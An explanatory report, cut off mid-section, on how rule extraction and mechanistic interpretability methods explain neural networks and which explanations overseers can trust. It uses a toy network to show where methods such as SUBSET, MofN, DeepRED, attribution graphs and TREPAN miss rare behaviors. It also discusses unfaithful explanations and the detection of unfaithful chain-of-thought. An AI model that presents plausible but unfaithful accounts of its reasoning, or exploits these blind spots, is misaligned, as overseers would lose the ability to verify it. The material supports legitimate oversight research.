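# Decompositional and behavioral explanations of neural networks, and which of them oversight should trust

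## What are decompositional and behavioral explanations?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. Trained networks read medical scans, steer cars and hold conversations, but training does not produce a written statement of the rule that connects a network's inputs to its outputs. Analysts can look for that rule in two ways. A decompositional explanation describes what the network's parts compute. A behavioral explanation is a simpler description that gives the same answers as the network, which an analyst writes by feeding in inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the parts.

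Researchers in a field called rule extraction drew this distinction in the 1990s, for networks that were tiny by today's standards. It is relevant to which explanations an overseer should trust, a problem that has grown since then. An overseer here is anyone who must judge whether a model is fit for use without having to rely on its developer's claims or the model's output about itself. Examples include regulators, outside evaluators and safety teams.

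### A network small enough to take apart

The simplest design is the feedforward network, which passes numbers through layers of units in one direction. The input layer holds the description of a case. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the following layer, and the last layer gives the answer. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The network's rule comes from training rather than from a person writing it, and *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes training as a search for weights and biases that bring the network's outputs close to the true ones.

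Here is a network with 20 yes/no inputs, each worth 1 when on and 0 when off, and two hidden units:

- Unit A fires when 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3 is above zero.
- Unit B fires when x₁₁ + x₁₂ + … + x₂₀ − 9.5 is above zero.
- The output is yes if A or B fires, and no otherwise.

When two of inputs 1 to 3 are on, A's total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so A fires. When only one is on, the total is −1 and A doesn't fire. B fires only when all ten of its inputs are on, since nine give a total of −0.5. Inputs 4 to 10 have no weight anywhere, so they don't affect the answer.

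The rule of this network can be read off its weights only because a person chose them to be readable. In a trained network, every weight can be inspected, but none has a label. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) contrasts this with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no tests, where the reason for a decision is the path the case took. A network has no such path. It may have millions of weights, and what they do depends on how they combine. Listing every input with its output also becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. The toy network has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, which a computer can run through in moments, but a network with 300 yes/no inputs has more possible input combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

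### The taxonomy of 1995

The first attempts to extract rules from neural networks date from the end of the 1980s. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to Stephen Gallant, who used a network as the knowledge base of an expert system (a program that reasons from stored rules) and needed a way to explain its inferences. Many other methods followed, with little in common. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed a scheme for comparing them, which later writers call the ADT taxonomy. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *The truth will come to light*, extended it to cover more types of network and explanations other than rules.

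The scheme has five dimensions: the expressive power of the rules, the translucency of the method, its need for a special training regime, the quality of the rules, and the complexity of the algorithm.

Expressive power is the form the rules take. Plain if-then rules need three statements to describe unit A (inputs 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3) and one statement with ten conditions to describe unit B. M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true, need one statement for each unit (2 of inputs 1 to 3 for A, and 10 of inputs 11 to 20 for B).

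The training regime matters because some methods work on any trained network, while others need one trained in a special way. The second kind is of little use to an overseer who receives a finished model. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich (2001) point out in *A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* that the specially trained network may also perform worse.

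Algorithmic complexity is how the work grows with the size of the network. An exhaustive search for rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Shortcuts make the search feasible, but Andrews and colleagues warn that shortcuts also make it easier to miss important rules that only a few examples represent. Unit B follows such a rule, because it fires on only one of the 1,024 possible settings of inputs 11 to 20.

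### Translucency

The two kinds of explanation differ in translucency, the degree to which a method uses the network's weights and architecture.

Decompositional methods, at one end, treat each hidden or output unit as a yes/no rule, find the combinations of incoming links that push the unit past its threshold, and then join the unit-level rules into one description of the whole network. On the toy network, an analyst would get "at least two of inputs 1 to 3" from A, "all of inputs 11 to 20" from B, and "either" from the output unit. This approach relies on treating each unit's activation as on or off, which is accurate for the toy network by construction but often only roughly accurate for others. Network size is another obstacle. *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, a 2020 paper on turning networks into decision trees, lists computational complexity and scalability among the difficulties of using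 decompositional methods on large networks.

The methods at the other end, which the 1995 scheme calls pedagogical and this report calls behavioral, assume no knowledge of the network's internals. The analyst runs the network on a set of cases, either from the training data or generated for the purpose, and gives the inputs and outputs to an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm produces a simpler model, called a surrogate, in the form of rules or a tree. Ras and colleagues credit Craven and Shavlik with the idea of treating rule extraction as a learning task, with the network's function as the thing to learn. These methods are called pedagogical because the surrogate learns from the network's outputs.

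Eclectic methods use the network's internals to guide the search, but state the result as a relation between inputs and outputs. An analyst who noticed that inputs 4 to 10 have no weight could drop them and query the network on all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of the remaining 13 inputs.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Validity interval analysis, a method from 1995, sets ranges for the activations of all the units in a network and narrows them, so it uses the network's internals. But Zhou classifies it as pedagogical, and its rules relate inputs directly to outputs. It seems eclectic by El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definition. The 1998 revision added a further category, "compositional", for methods that fit none of the others, mainly ones that extract finite-state machines from networks with feedback loops.

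*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on the statistics of explanation, treats every explanation as a surrogate, including one built from internals. It defines an explanatory task by three choices: which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kind of explanation is allowed, and how to score the mismatch between the explanation and the network. On this view, the families differ mostly in the questions they address. Someone can answer "What is the output for this input?" without looking inside the network, but has to look inside to answer "What would the output be if someone held unit A at zero?"

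### Access, and the methods in use now

The methods an overseer can use depend on how much access the developer gives. Black-box access lets an overseer only query the model, while white-box access also lets them inspect its weights and activations. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, a 2020 survey, notes that decompositional methods require full access to the network. Behavioral methods work with either kind of access, so they are the only option for an overseer with black-box access.

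*Surrogate Fidelity*, a June 2026 paper on language models, tests whether an overseer could study an open model and apply the findings to a closed one. It uses attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Most of the internal properties it examines predicted the models' attributions poorly, while measures available through an ordinary programming interface did better. This is some evidence against using an open model's internals as a substitute for access to the closed one.

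The table classifies some older and current methods by what each one requires and what claims it produces. Some of the current methods have variants that belong in another row.

| Family | Access needed | Methods of the 1990s | Methods in use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompositional | White-box | KT, Subset, RX | Circuits, activation patching, sparse-autoencoder features, natural language autoencoders |
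| Behavioral | Black-box | TREPAN, BIO-RE | LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out attribution |
| Eclectic | White-box | DEDEC | Integrated gradients and other gradient-based attributions |

### Accuracy, fidelity, consistency, comprehensibility

The quality dimension of the taxonomy has four criteria. Accuracy is how often the extracted rules give the true answer on cases they were not built from. Fidelity is how often they give the network's answer. In the notation of Zhou, slightly simplified:

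accuracy = 1 − Prob[rules(x) ≠ truth(x)]

fidelity = 1 − Prob[rules(x) ≠ network(x)]

Suppose the network gets 90 of 100 test cases right. Rules that copy all its answers have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Rules that are always right have 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity, because they differ from the network on the 10 cases it gets wrong.

The network and the rules have to be compared case by case. Andrews and colleagues define the measure as agreement between the "generalization performance" of the network and that of the rules, which could be misread as a comparison of two scores. If the network gets ten of 100 cases wrong and the rules get a different ten wrong, their scores are identical, but they agree on only 80 cases.

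Zhou argues that accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the network errs, because the rules cannot then match both the network and the truth. Several research groups had found that their extracted rules generalized better than the network they came from, and making those rules match the network perfectly would have made them worse at the task. Zhou therefore recommends dropping fidelity as a criterion when the rules are meant as a readable replacement for the network, and dropping accuracy when they are meant to help someone understand it. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, makes the same argument for modern systems and calls an explanation that outperforms the network "an actively bad result", because it can hide the network's limitations. (In that title, "white box" means a readable model, not a kind of access.) An overseer is nearly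 always judging a network that will stay in use, so fidelity is the relevant criterion. The network's own accuracy still matters, and the way to measure it is to test the network.

Andrews and colleagues call a method consistent if repeated runs on the same trained network produce the same rules. Zhou calls it consistent if rules from different training sessions classify test cases the same way. Zhou's definition is looser because the rules can be worded differently, but stricter because they must agree even if the network has changed between sessions.

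Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules, and it is usually measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each. The count depends on the language in which the rules are written. The toy network's function can be written as four if-then rules with sixteen conditions in total, or as two M-of-N rules. For safety-critical uses, Andrews and colleagues would put accuracy and fidelity ahead of comprehensibility. Giving readability lower priority is sensible, but Zhou later showed that accuracy and fidelity conflict with each other.

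### Plausible and faithful

A rule set can do well on all four criteria and still misdescribe what happens inside the network. Suppose that in every available test case input 4 happens to have the same value as input 1, and inputs 11 to 20 are never all on together. Then the rule "yes if at least two of inputs 2, 3 and 4 are on" has 100% fidelity on those cases. But the rule uses input 4, which has no weight in the network, and leaves out input 1, which has some.

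*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. A faithful explanation identifies the causes or steps the network uses, whereas a merely high-fidelity one matches the network's outputs. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce convincing reasons, but these may have nothing to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

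An explanation based on a network's internal activity can still be unfaithful. Natural language autoencoders describe this activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an October 2026 paper, gives the example of a description of a model as deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful. The paper recommends checks that an explanation could fail. If randomizing the network's weights doesn't change a method's output, that output explains nothing about the network.

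*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a February 2026 paper, proposes one based on prediction, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test would expose the false rule about input 4. With inputs 1 and 2 on, the rule predicts that switching input 4 on or off will change the model's output, but the output stays the same.

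But correctly predicting a network's outputs doesn't show that an explanation describes the steps the network takes. Suppose we replace unit A with three hidden units, one for each pair among inputs 1 to 3, and let the output be yes if any of them or B fires. The new network gives the same answer as the old one on all 1,048,576 inputs but uses different steps, so no set of queries can distinguish the two. Whether an overseer needs to distinguish them depends on the claim being checked.

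### Three claims an overseer may want to support

One kind of claim describes how the model behaves on typical inputs. For example, if each input of the toy network is on half the time, independently of the others, the output is yes in just over half of all cases, almost always because at least two of inputs 1 to 3 are on. A claim like this needs a stated set of inputs and their frequencies, because it may not be true if the frequencies change.

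Another kind of claim is about what caused a decision. Ras and colleagues give the example of a person who asks whether race influenced an outcome. Suppose inputs 1, 2 and 7 are on and the output is yes. Switching off input 1 changes the output to no, but switching off input 7 does not, so input 1 mattered in this case and input 7 did not. The word "cause" needs some care even in a network this small. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all on and B is inactive, switching off any one of the three leaves the output unchanged, even though together they are the whole reason for it.

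The most demanding claim is that the model never does a certain thing, such as "the output is never yes when inputs 1 to 3 are all off". Those three inputs are off in 131,072 cases, and the claim holds in all but the 128 where inputs 11 to 20 are all on. A tester who tried 100 of these cases at random would miss every exception about nine times in ten. Andrews and colleagues, who founded the taxonomy, wrote in 2001 that rule extraction at the time did not prove that a network behaves according to a specification. They considered it a promising but indirect route to verification, because it gave engineers a set of rules to compare with the specification.

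## How does a method read an explanation from a network's internals?

The first decompositional methods produced a rule for each unit of a network and then combined the rules. Current methods for language models also break the network into parts, but they choose the parts differently and usually explain one behavior or output at a time. The toy network with 20 yes/no inputs can illustrate both approaches. Unit A fires when at least two of inputs 1 to 3 are on, unit B fires when inputs 11 to 20 are all on, and the network outputs yes if either unit fires.

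### Searching for inputs that make a unit fire

*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced KT, an algorithm that searches a trained network for combinations of inputs that determine whether a unit fires. KT finds confirming rules, which guarantee that the unit fires, and disconfirming rules, which guarantee that it doesn't. Fu demonstrated it on detecting wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, from infrared sensor readings.

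*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a similar search called SUBSET. In its simplest form, the algorithm tries each link into a unit, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. If the weights in a set exceed the unit's threshold whatever the other inputs are, the set becomes a rule. The algorithm then deletes any rule that a shorter one makes redundant.

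For unit A, the search returns three rules with two conditions each, and for unit B it returns one rule with ten conditions. Random queries would usually miss B's combination of ten conditions, but an analyst who can add up the weights finds it immediately, without needing an example of it.

The signs of the weights shorten the search. An input with a positive weight can only push a unit toward firing, so a rule for firing never needs to require that input to be off. For a unit with 20 inputs, this cuts the number of candidate rules from 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion, since each input could be on, off or absent from the rule) to 2²⁰ (about a million). If a unit also has negative weights, SUBSET first finds sets of positively weighted inputs that pass the threshold. For each set, it then looks for sets of negatively weighted inputs strong enough to cancel it, and adds the condition that no canceling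 set is fully on.

Combining the unit rules is easy when the answer is yes, because either unit being on is enough. For the answer to be no, both units must be off. Unit A is off when two of its three inputs are off, which can happen in three ways, and unit B is off when any one of its ten inputs is off, so there are 3 × 10 = 30 rules. In networks with more layers, the number of rules keeps multiplying and becomes unmanageable.

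The search within a single unit can also take too long. A unit with 20 equally weighted inputs that fires when at least 10 are on has 184,756 minimal rules, one for each choice of ten inputs. A single "10 of 20" rule is equivalent to all of them combined. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a review, classes KT as exponential, meaning that its running time can multiply with each added input. It classes a later method by Tsukimoto as polynomial, meaning that its running time grows far more slowly as inputs are added.

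Practical versions therefore stop the search early. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano's 1988 version of the method limited the number of conditions in a rule. With any limit below ten, the search could not find unit B's rule. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of rules per unit. Their SUBSET still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for a network that recognizes promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. When they tightened the limits to get a list short enough to print, the rules were wrong on about a quarter of the training examples.

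### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's rules often repeated a pattern. One of their example units has equal positive links from B, C and D and an equally strong negative link from E. SUBSET describes it with four rules, but "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E" is enough. Their second algorithm, MofN, searches for rules of this form directly:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight, until no two groups are closer than 0.25.
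2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete groups that make no difference to whether the unit fires.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
5. Write each unit as a rule that counts how many inputs in each group are on, multiplies the counts by the group weights and compares the total with the threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to "at least m of n".

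The paper's example is a unit with four links that have an average weight of 1.1 and three that have an average of 6.1. If the unit's threshold is 11, one strong link and all four weak ones give 10.5, which is too little, while two strong links alone give 12.2, which is enough. The weak links therefore never matter, and the unit's rule is "2 of 3" strong links. Unit A gets the same kind of rule, and the unit with 20 equal inputs gets its single "10 of 20" rule. The algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, because it works with groups of links instead of trying every combination.

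Step 3 uses two tests. The first is arithmetic and keeps a group of links if the group could ever change whether the unit fires. Unit B's ten links pass because together they exceed 9.5. The second test runs the training examples through the network, sets the input from each group to zero in turn, and deletes the group if this never changes whether the unit fires. If inputs 11 to 20 are never all on in the training examples, this test deletes B's links, and the method loses the rare rule even though it has full access to the weights.

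Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on networks that they had set up from biologists' rules about DNA and then trained on examples. On one task, finding the boundaries where cells cut out superfluous DNA, MofN's rules gave the network's answer on 93% of the training examples, compared with 86% for SUBSET's. On the examples that the network got wrong, MofN's rules agreed with it only 31% of the time, and on the promoter task only 10%. There were few such examples, but an overseer would be particularly interested in them. Towell and Shavlik concede that the promoter rules are "somewhat murky", though far easier to follow than the roughly 3,000 links they replaced.

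Both algorithms assume that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. Suppose two hidden units, each with an activation of 0.6, feed a third unit through weights of 1, and the third unit has a threshold of 1.5. An analyst who counts both as "on" gets a total of 2 and concludes that the third unit fires, but the real total is 1.2, so it doesn't fire. Towell and Shavlik considered the assumption mild because a steeper activation function pushes units toward 0 or 1, but making the function steeper changes the network.

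They also assume that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged, which lets them label the rules with the biologists' original terms. A network that starts from random weights has no such terms. They warn that many weak links, each too small to appear in a rule, can together change a unit's output. They see no way to limit the kinds of errors this causes, short of copying the network exactly.

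### Passing ranges through the layers

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) drops the assumption that each unit is either on or off. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units, so a rule for any one unit may mean little. The paper's method, validity interval analysis, therefore works on the network as a whole.

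The method gives each unit a range of possible activations, which is 0 to 1 if nothing more is known. A forward pass calculates the lowest and highest total that each unit could receive from the layer before, and narrows that unit's range accordingly. A backward pass uses the ranges in a later layer to rule out values in an earlier one. Both use linear programming, a technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under given limits. The passes repeat, and the ranges never widen. If no set of activations fits all the ranges, the starting assumptions contradict each other.

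To check the rule "if inputs 1 and 2 are on, the answer is yes", an analyst fixes those inputs at 1, lets the other 18 take any value from 0 to 1, and assumes the answer is no. In the forward pass, A's total lies between 2 + 2 + 0 − 3 = 1 and 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. So A fires and the answer is yes, which contradicts the assumption. This proves the rule for all 262,144 input combinations it covers. In a backward pass, if input 1 is on and A is off, then 2 + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3 is at most zero. So x₂ + x₃ is at most 0.5, and inputs 2 and 3 must both be off.

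The method still needs candidate rules to check. In the main experiment, Thrun started from a single input for which the network's answer was known, then widened the range of each input value step by step for as long as the analysis could confirm the rule. The network modeled a robot arm with five joints, and the question was which joint angles would make the arm hit the table it stood on. One rule consisted only of upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all configurations. About 11 rules covered half of the configurations, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because each rule near the boundary between safe and unsafe covered a very small share of them.

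Thrun notes that linear programming is slow when it has to run many times, and that the analysis treats each layer of weights separately. This leaves the ranges wider than they need to be, so the analysis can fail to confirm a correct rule. Thrun also doubts that every network has a compact set of rules, suggesting that networks may be "their own best description".

### Working backward through a deep network

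Most early decompositional algorithms could handle only one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended an earlier method to networks with any number of layers. DeepRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activation of every unit. It then fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer. For each test in this tree, such as "unit 3 is above 0.5", it fits another tree that predicts the result of the test from the previous layer. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another and deletes contradictory conditions.

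The benefit is clearest on a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand to compute parity, meaning whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. Parity is hard to learn from examples because changing any single input changes the answer. A decision tree trained only on the network's inputs and outputs never did better than chance on new cases. DeepRED used 150 of the 256 possible inputs and produced rules that matched the network on all the others. It could do this because the network combines its inputs in stages, and DeepRED learns each stage separately. With four inputs, for instance, four well-chosen examples can include every combination of inputs 1 and 2 and every combination of inputs 3 and 4, which is enough to learn each stage. The resulting rules were exact but hardly readable, since parity on eight inputs takes 128 rules with eight conditions each.

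On one artificial task that suited decision trees, the purely behavioral tree was simpler than DeepRED's rules and matched the network more closely. DeepRED also shares a weakness with the data test in MofN. It builds its trees from recorded activations and never adds up the weights, so if unit B stays off in every recorded example, no tree will include it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe methods of this kind as fitting a surrogate to each unit. That makes them decompositional, but each surrogate still depends on its data as a behavioral one does.

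About 46% of the DeepRED runs ran out of memory or time before finishing. For a network with 784 inputs and 17 other units that read images of handwritten digits, only four of 21 runs finished, and those needed a preliminary step that removed unimportant inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, trace the problem to the substitution step. If a rule has three conditions and DeepRED replaces each with ten rules about the previous layer, it has to combine them in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

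ECLAIRE learns rules that predict directly from the inputs when the whole set of conditions holds, instead of rewriting the conditions one by one. It does this separately for each hidden layer. This makes the running time polynomial, growing in proportion to the number of layers and the cube of the number of training examples. In its developers' tests on six tasks, including cancer prognosis and particle detection, ECLAIRE's rules were more accurate and easier to read than those of DeepRED and its successor REM-D. The experiments used ordinary feedforward networks of modest size, on a 2016 laptop.

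### Finding a circuit by ablation

A language model is more complicated. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, in which each token has a list of numbers that successive layers add to. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which are small feedforward networks, process each token's numbers separately. The last step gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The units in between take graded values, and many respond to several unrelated things, so a list of rules for each unit would be inaccurate and unreadable.

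A method can make the problem manageable by explaining a single behavior. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the usual definition of a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that supports a specific computation. To find one by ablation, an analyst chooses inputs on which the model shows the behavior and a way to score that behavior. They then remove components or connections one at a time, keep those whose removal lowers the score, and check whether the remaining circuit produces the behavior by itself. Towell and Shavlik did something similar in 1993 by zeroing groups of links.

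Suppose the behavior is that the toy network answers yes when only inputs 1 and 2 are on. If the analyst holds unit A at zero, the answer changes to no, but holding B at zero changes nothing. So the circuit runs from inputs 1 and 2 through A to the output. Leaving out B is correct for this behavior but would be wrong in a description of the whole network. To find B's role, the analyst would have to include a case where inputs 11 to 20 are all on.

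Analysts often replace a unit's activation with its average or with its activation on a contrasting input, rather than with zero, because forcing a unit to zero may disturb the rest of the network if the unit is never at zero in normal use. Using the activation from a contrasting input is called activation patching. In this network, the analyst could run it with only input 1 on, copy A's activation, and paste it into the run with inputs 1 and 2 on. The answer changes to no, which shows that the difference between the two cases affects the answer through A.

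Testing each component once takes one run per component, far fewer than testing every combination, but redundancy can make the results misleading. For example, the rewired version of the toy network has a separate unit for each pair among inputs 1 to 3. When all three inputs are on, all three pair units fire, and removing any one of them does not change the output. An analyst who keeps deleting units that seem unnecessary will end up with a single pair unit, and the order of deletion determines which one.

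### Sparse features

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. This is a particular problem when a unit responds to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to re-describe a layer in terms of parts that are easier to name, called features. It is a small extra network that analysts train on a model's recorded activations. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder computes

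f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers set in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list f holds the features. It is usually much longer than x, but training rewards the autoencoder for keeping most of its entries at zero while making x̂ as close to x as possible. So each x becomes a sum of a few active features. Analysts interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.

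An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that autoencoders reconstruct activations, whereas transcoders imitate what an MLP block does to them. A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it receives the block's input and has to produce the block's output through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

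A transcoder is a surrogate, like the trees in DeepRED. It learns from examples of a block's inputs and outputs, and another set of features could fit those examples about as well. Analysts then read the transcoder's weights rather than the model's own.

### Drawing an attribution graph

An attribution graph uses features to trace how a model produced one output on one prompt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the method in March 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.).

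The analyst first builds a replacement model, in which transcoders take the place of the MLP blocks. Transcoders are imperfect, so the analyst adds an error term at each point, equal to the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the resulting local replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The analyst also freezes the attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on each of the others. With these held fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes linear, and its size is

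A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of that activity on the target t. For single-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* calculates w from what the source feature writes, how the frozen model carries this forward, and what the target feature reads.

The toy network needs no transcoder, so its graph is simple. When inputs 1 and 2 are on, each has an activity of 1 and a weight of 2, so each contributes 2 to unit A. Input 3 has the same weight but is off, so it contributes 0 and drops out of the graph. The contributions add up to 4, and adding the bias of −3 gives A's total of 1. Before pruning, the contributions and bias always add up to a unit's total. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, uses this fact to measure how much pruning removes. Unlike a rule, the attribution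 graph accounts only for this one answer, so it doesn't show that inputs 1 and 3 would also have produced a yes.

A graph for a language model can have thousands of nodes, representing the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. Analysts remove the weak nodes and connections, then group related features into "supernodes" and label them. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favor "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This step matters because the graph describes the replacement model, and only an intervention on the original model shows whether it works the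 same way.

### How much the graphs cover

Anthropic's researchers reported modest coverage. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders and left out the error terms, the resulting model gave the same output as the original in about half of cases. Including the error terms makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so that match isn't evidence that the features are right. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those case studies captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. "Satisfying" is the researchers' own judgment, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity.

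Error nodes contain whatever the features miss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) calls them "opaque", meaning that an analyst can see that an error node influenced the output but not what it represented. The paper uses a completeness score to measure how free a graph is of error nodes. The score takes the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that matter more to the output. If a node receives 3 units of influence from features and 1 from an error node, its share is 0.75. A high score means that the graph consists mostly of features, whether or not anyone has interpreted them correctly.

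Freezing the attention pattern leaves another gap. If the model's answer depended on information moved from one token to another, the graph includes that information but doesn't explain why attention moved it.

### What changed in 2026

Better transcoders have brought small gains so far. *Cross-Layer TopK*, from November 2026, lets the layers of a transcoder share a total of 360 active features per token instead of giving each layer a fixed number. Over 100 prompts, this raised the completeness score by 0.008. The replacement score, a related measure that follows whole paths from the prompt to the output, rose by 0.04. Tools have also become easier to get. *CLT-Forge* (2026), for example, is a library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing graphs with them.

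*ADAG* (2026) traces influence through the model's own MLP neurons instead of through transcoders. The model runs unchanged, so the method avoids the question of whether a trained substitute resembles the original. It simplifies only the backward calculation that assigns influence, though that calculation is still an approximation. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so ADAG groups them by their attributions and automatically generates descriptions of the groups.

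Graphs of what changed between two versions of a model may be one of the more useful developments for an overseer. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained further in reasoning. The adapter's features represent only the difference between the two models, and they interact through the base model. To avoid error nodes, the researchers traced responses generated by the base model with the adapter attached, so the graphs explain an approximation of the reasoning model rather than the reasoning model itself.

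Labeling the graphs takes a lot of human work. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts still derived the final circuit. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) automates the grouping and labeling, and suggests that this could allow a broad search for interesting graphs without a person choosing each prompt. The paper tests the method on one model, with 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The grouping ignores each feature's layer and token and how influence flows between features, all of which a human analyst would use.

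Graph size remains a practical limit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs don't fit in memory. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to judge whether code written by a model is correct, keeps at most 8,192 features and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. An AI agent working on a software task may read and write many pages.

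## How does a method explain a network from its answers alone?

A behavioral method fits a surrogate model to a network's answers and ignores the network's parts. Its explanation depends on the choice of inputs and the kind of surrogate. A decompositional method describes the parts, so it has more to describe as the network grows.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which describes a whole network as a decision tree. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm takes labeled examples, splits them by the test that best separates the labels, and repeats the process on each branch. Every split leaves fewer examples in each branch. If 400 examples divide evenly, a branch four levels down has only 25, so the algorithm has little evidence for choosing the lower tests.

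TREPAN avoids this shortage by using the network as an oracle, meaning a source that can label any case on request:

1. Run the network on its own training examples and replace the true labels with the network's answers.
2. Pick the unfinished node of the tree where an extra test would help most (at first there is only the root).
3. Gather at least 1,000 cases that reach this node, using training examples first and new queries for the rest.
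4. Choose the test that best separates the network's answers, and add a branch for each outcome.
5. Decide whether each new branch needs further tests.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no unfinished nodes remain or the tree reaches its size limit.

The queries in step 3 must satisfy every test above the node. If a case reaches the node only when input 1 is on and at least one of inputs 2 and 3 is on, TREPAN generates only cases like that. It fills in the remaining values at random, using each input's frequency in the training data. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains that a short tree often can't match a network everywhere, so it should match best where real cases are likely. But TREPAN draws each value separately, so a query can combine values that never occur together in practice.

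For step 2, TREPAN scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree currently gives the network's answer for them. A node that receives 40% of cases and is right about 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A node that is right only half the time but receives 5% of cases scores 0.025, so it has to wait.

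The tests in step 4 have the m-of-n form. TREPAN starts with the best test on a single input and adds conditions one at a time. Each time, it either keeps m the same or raises it by one, so "at least 1 of inputs 1 and 2" can become "at least 1 of inputs 1, 2 and 3" or "at least 2 of inputs 1, 2 and 3".

In step 5, a branch becomes a leaf, which gives a fixed answer, if nearly all the cases reaching it get the same answer from the network. TREPAN keeps querying until

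Prob(p < 1 − ε) < δ

where p is the true share of the most common answer at that node. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, so a branch could become a leaf once TREPAN was 95% confident that at least 95% of its cases had the same answer. They also limited each tree to 15 tests.

### A surrogate of the example network

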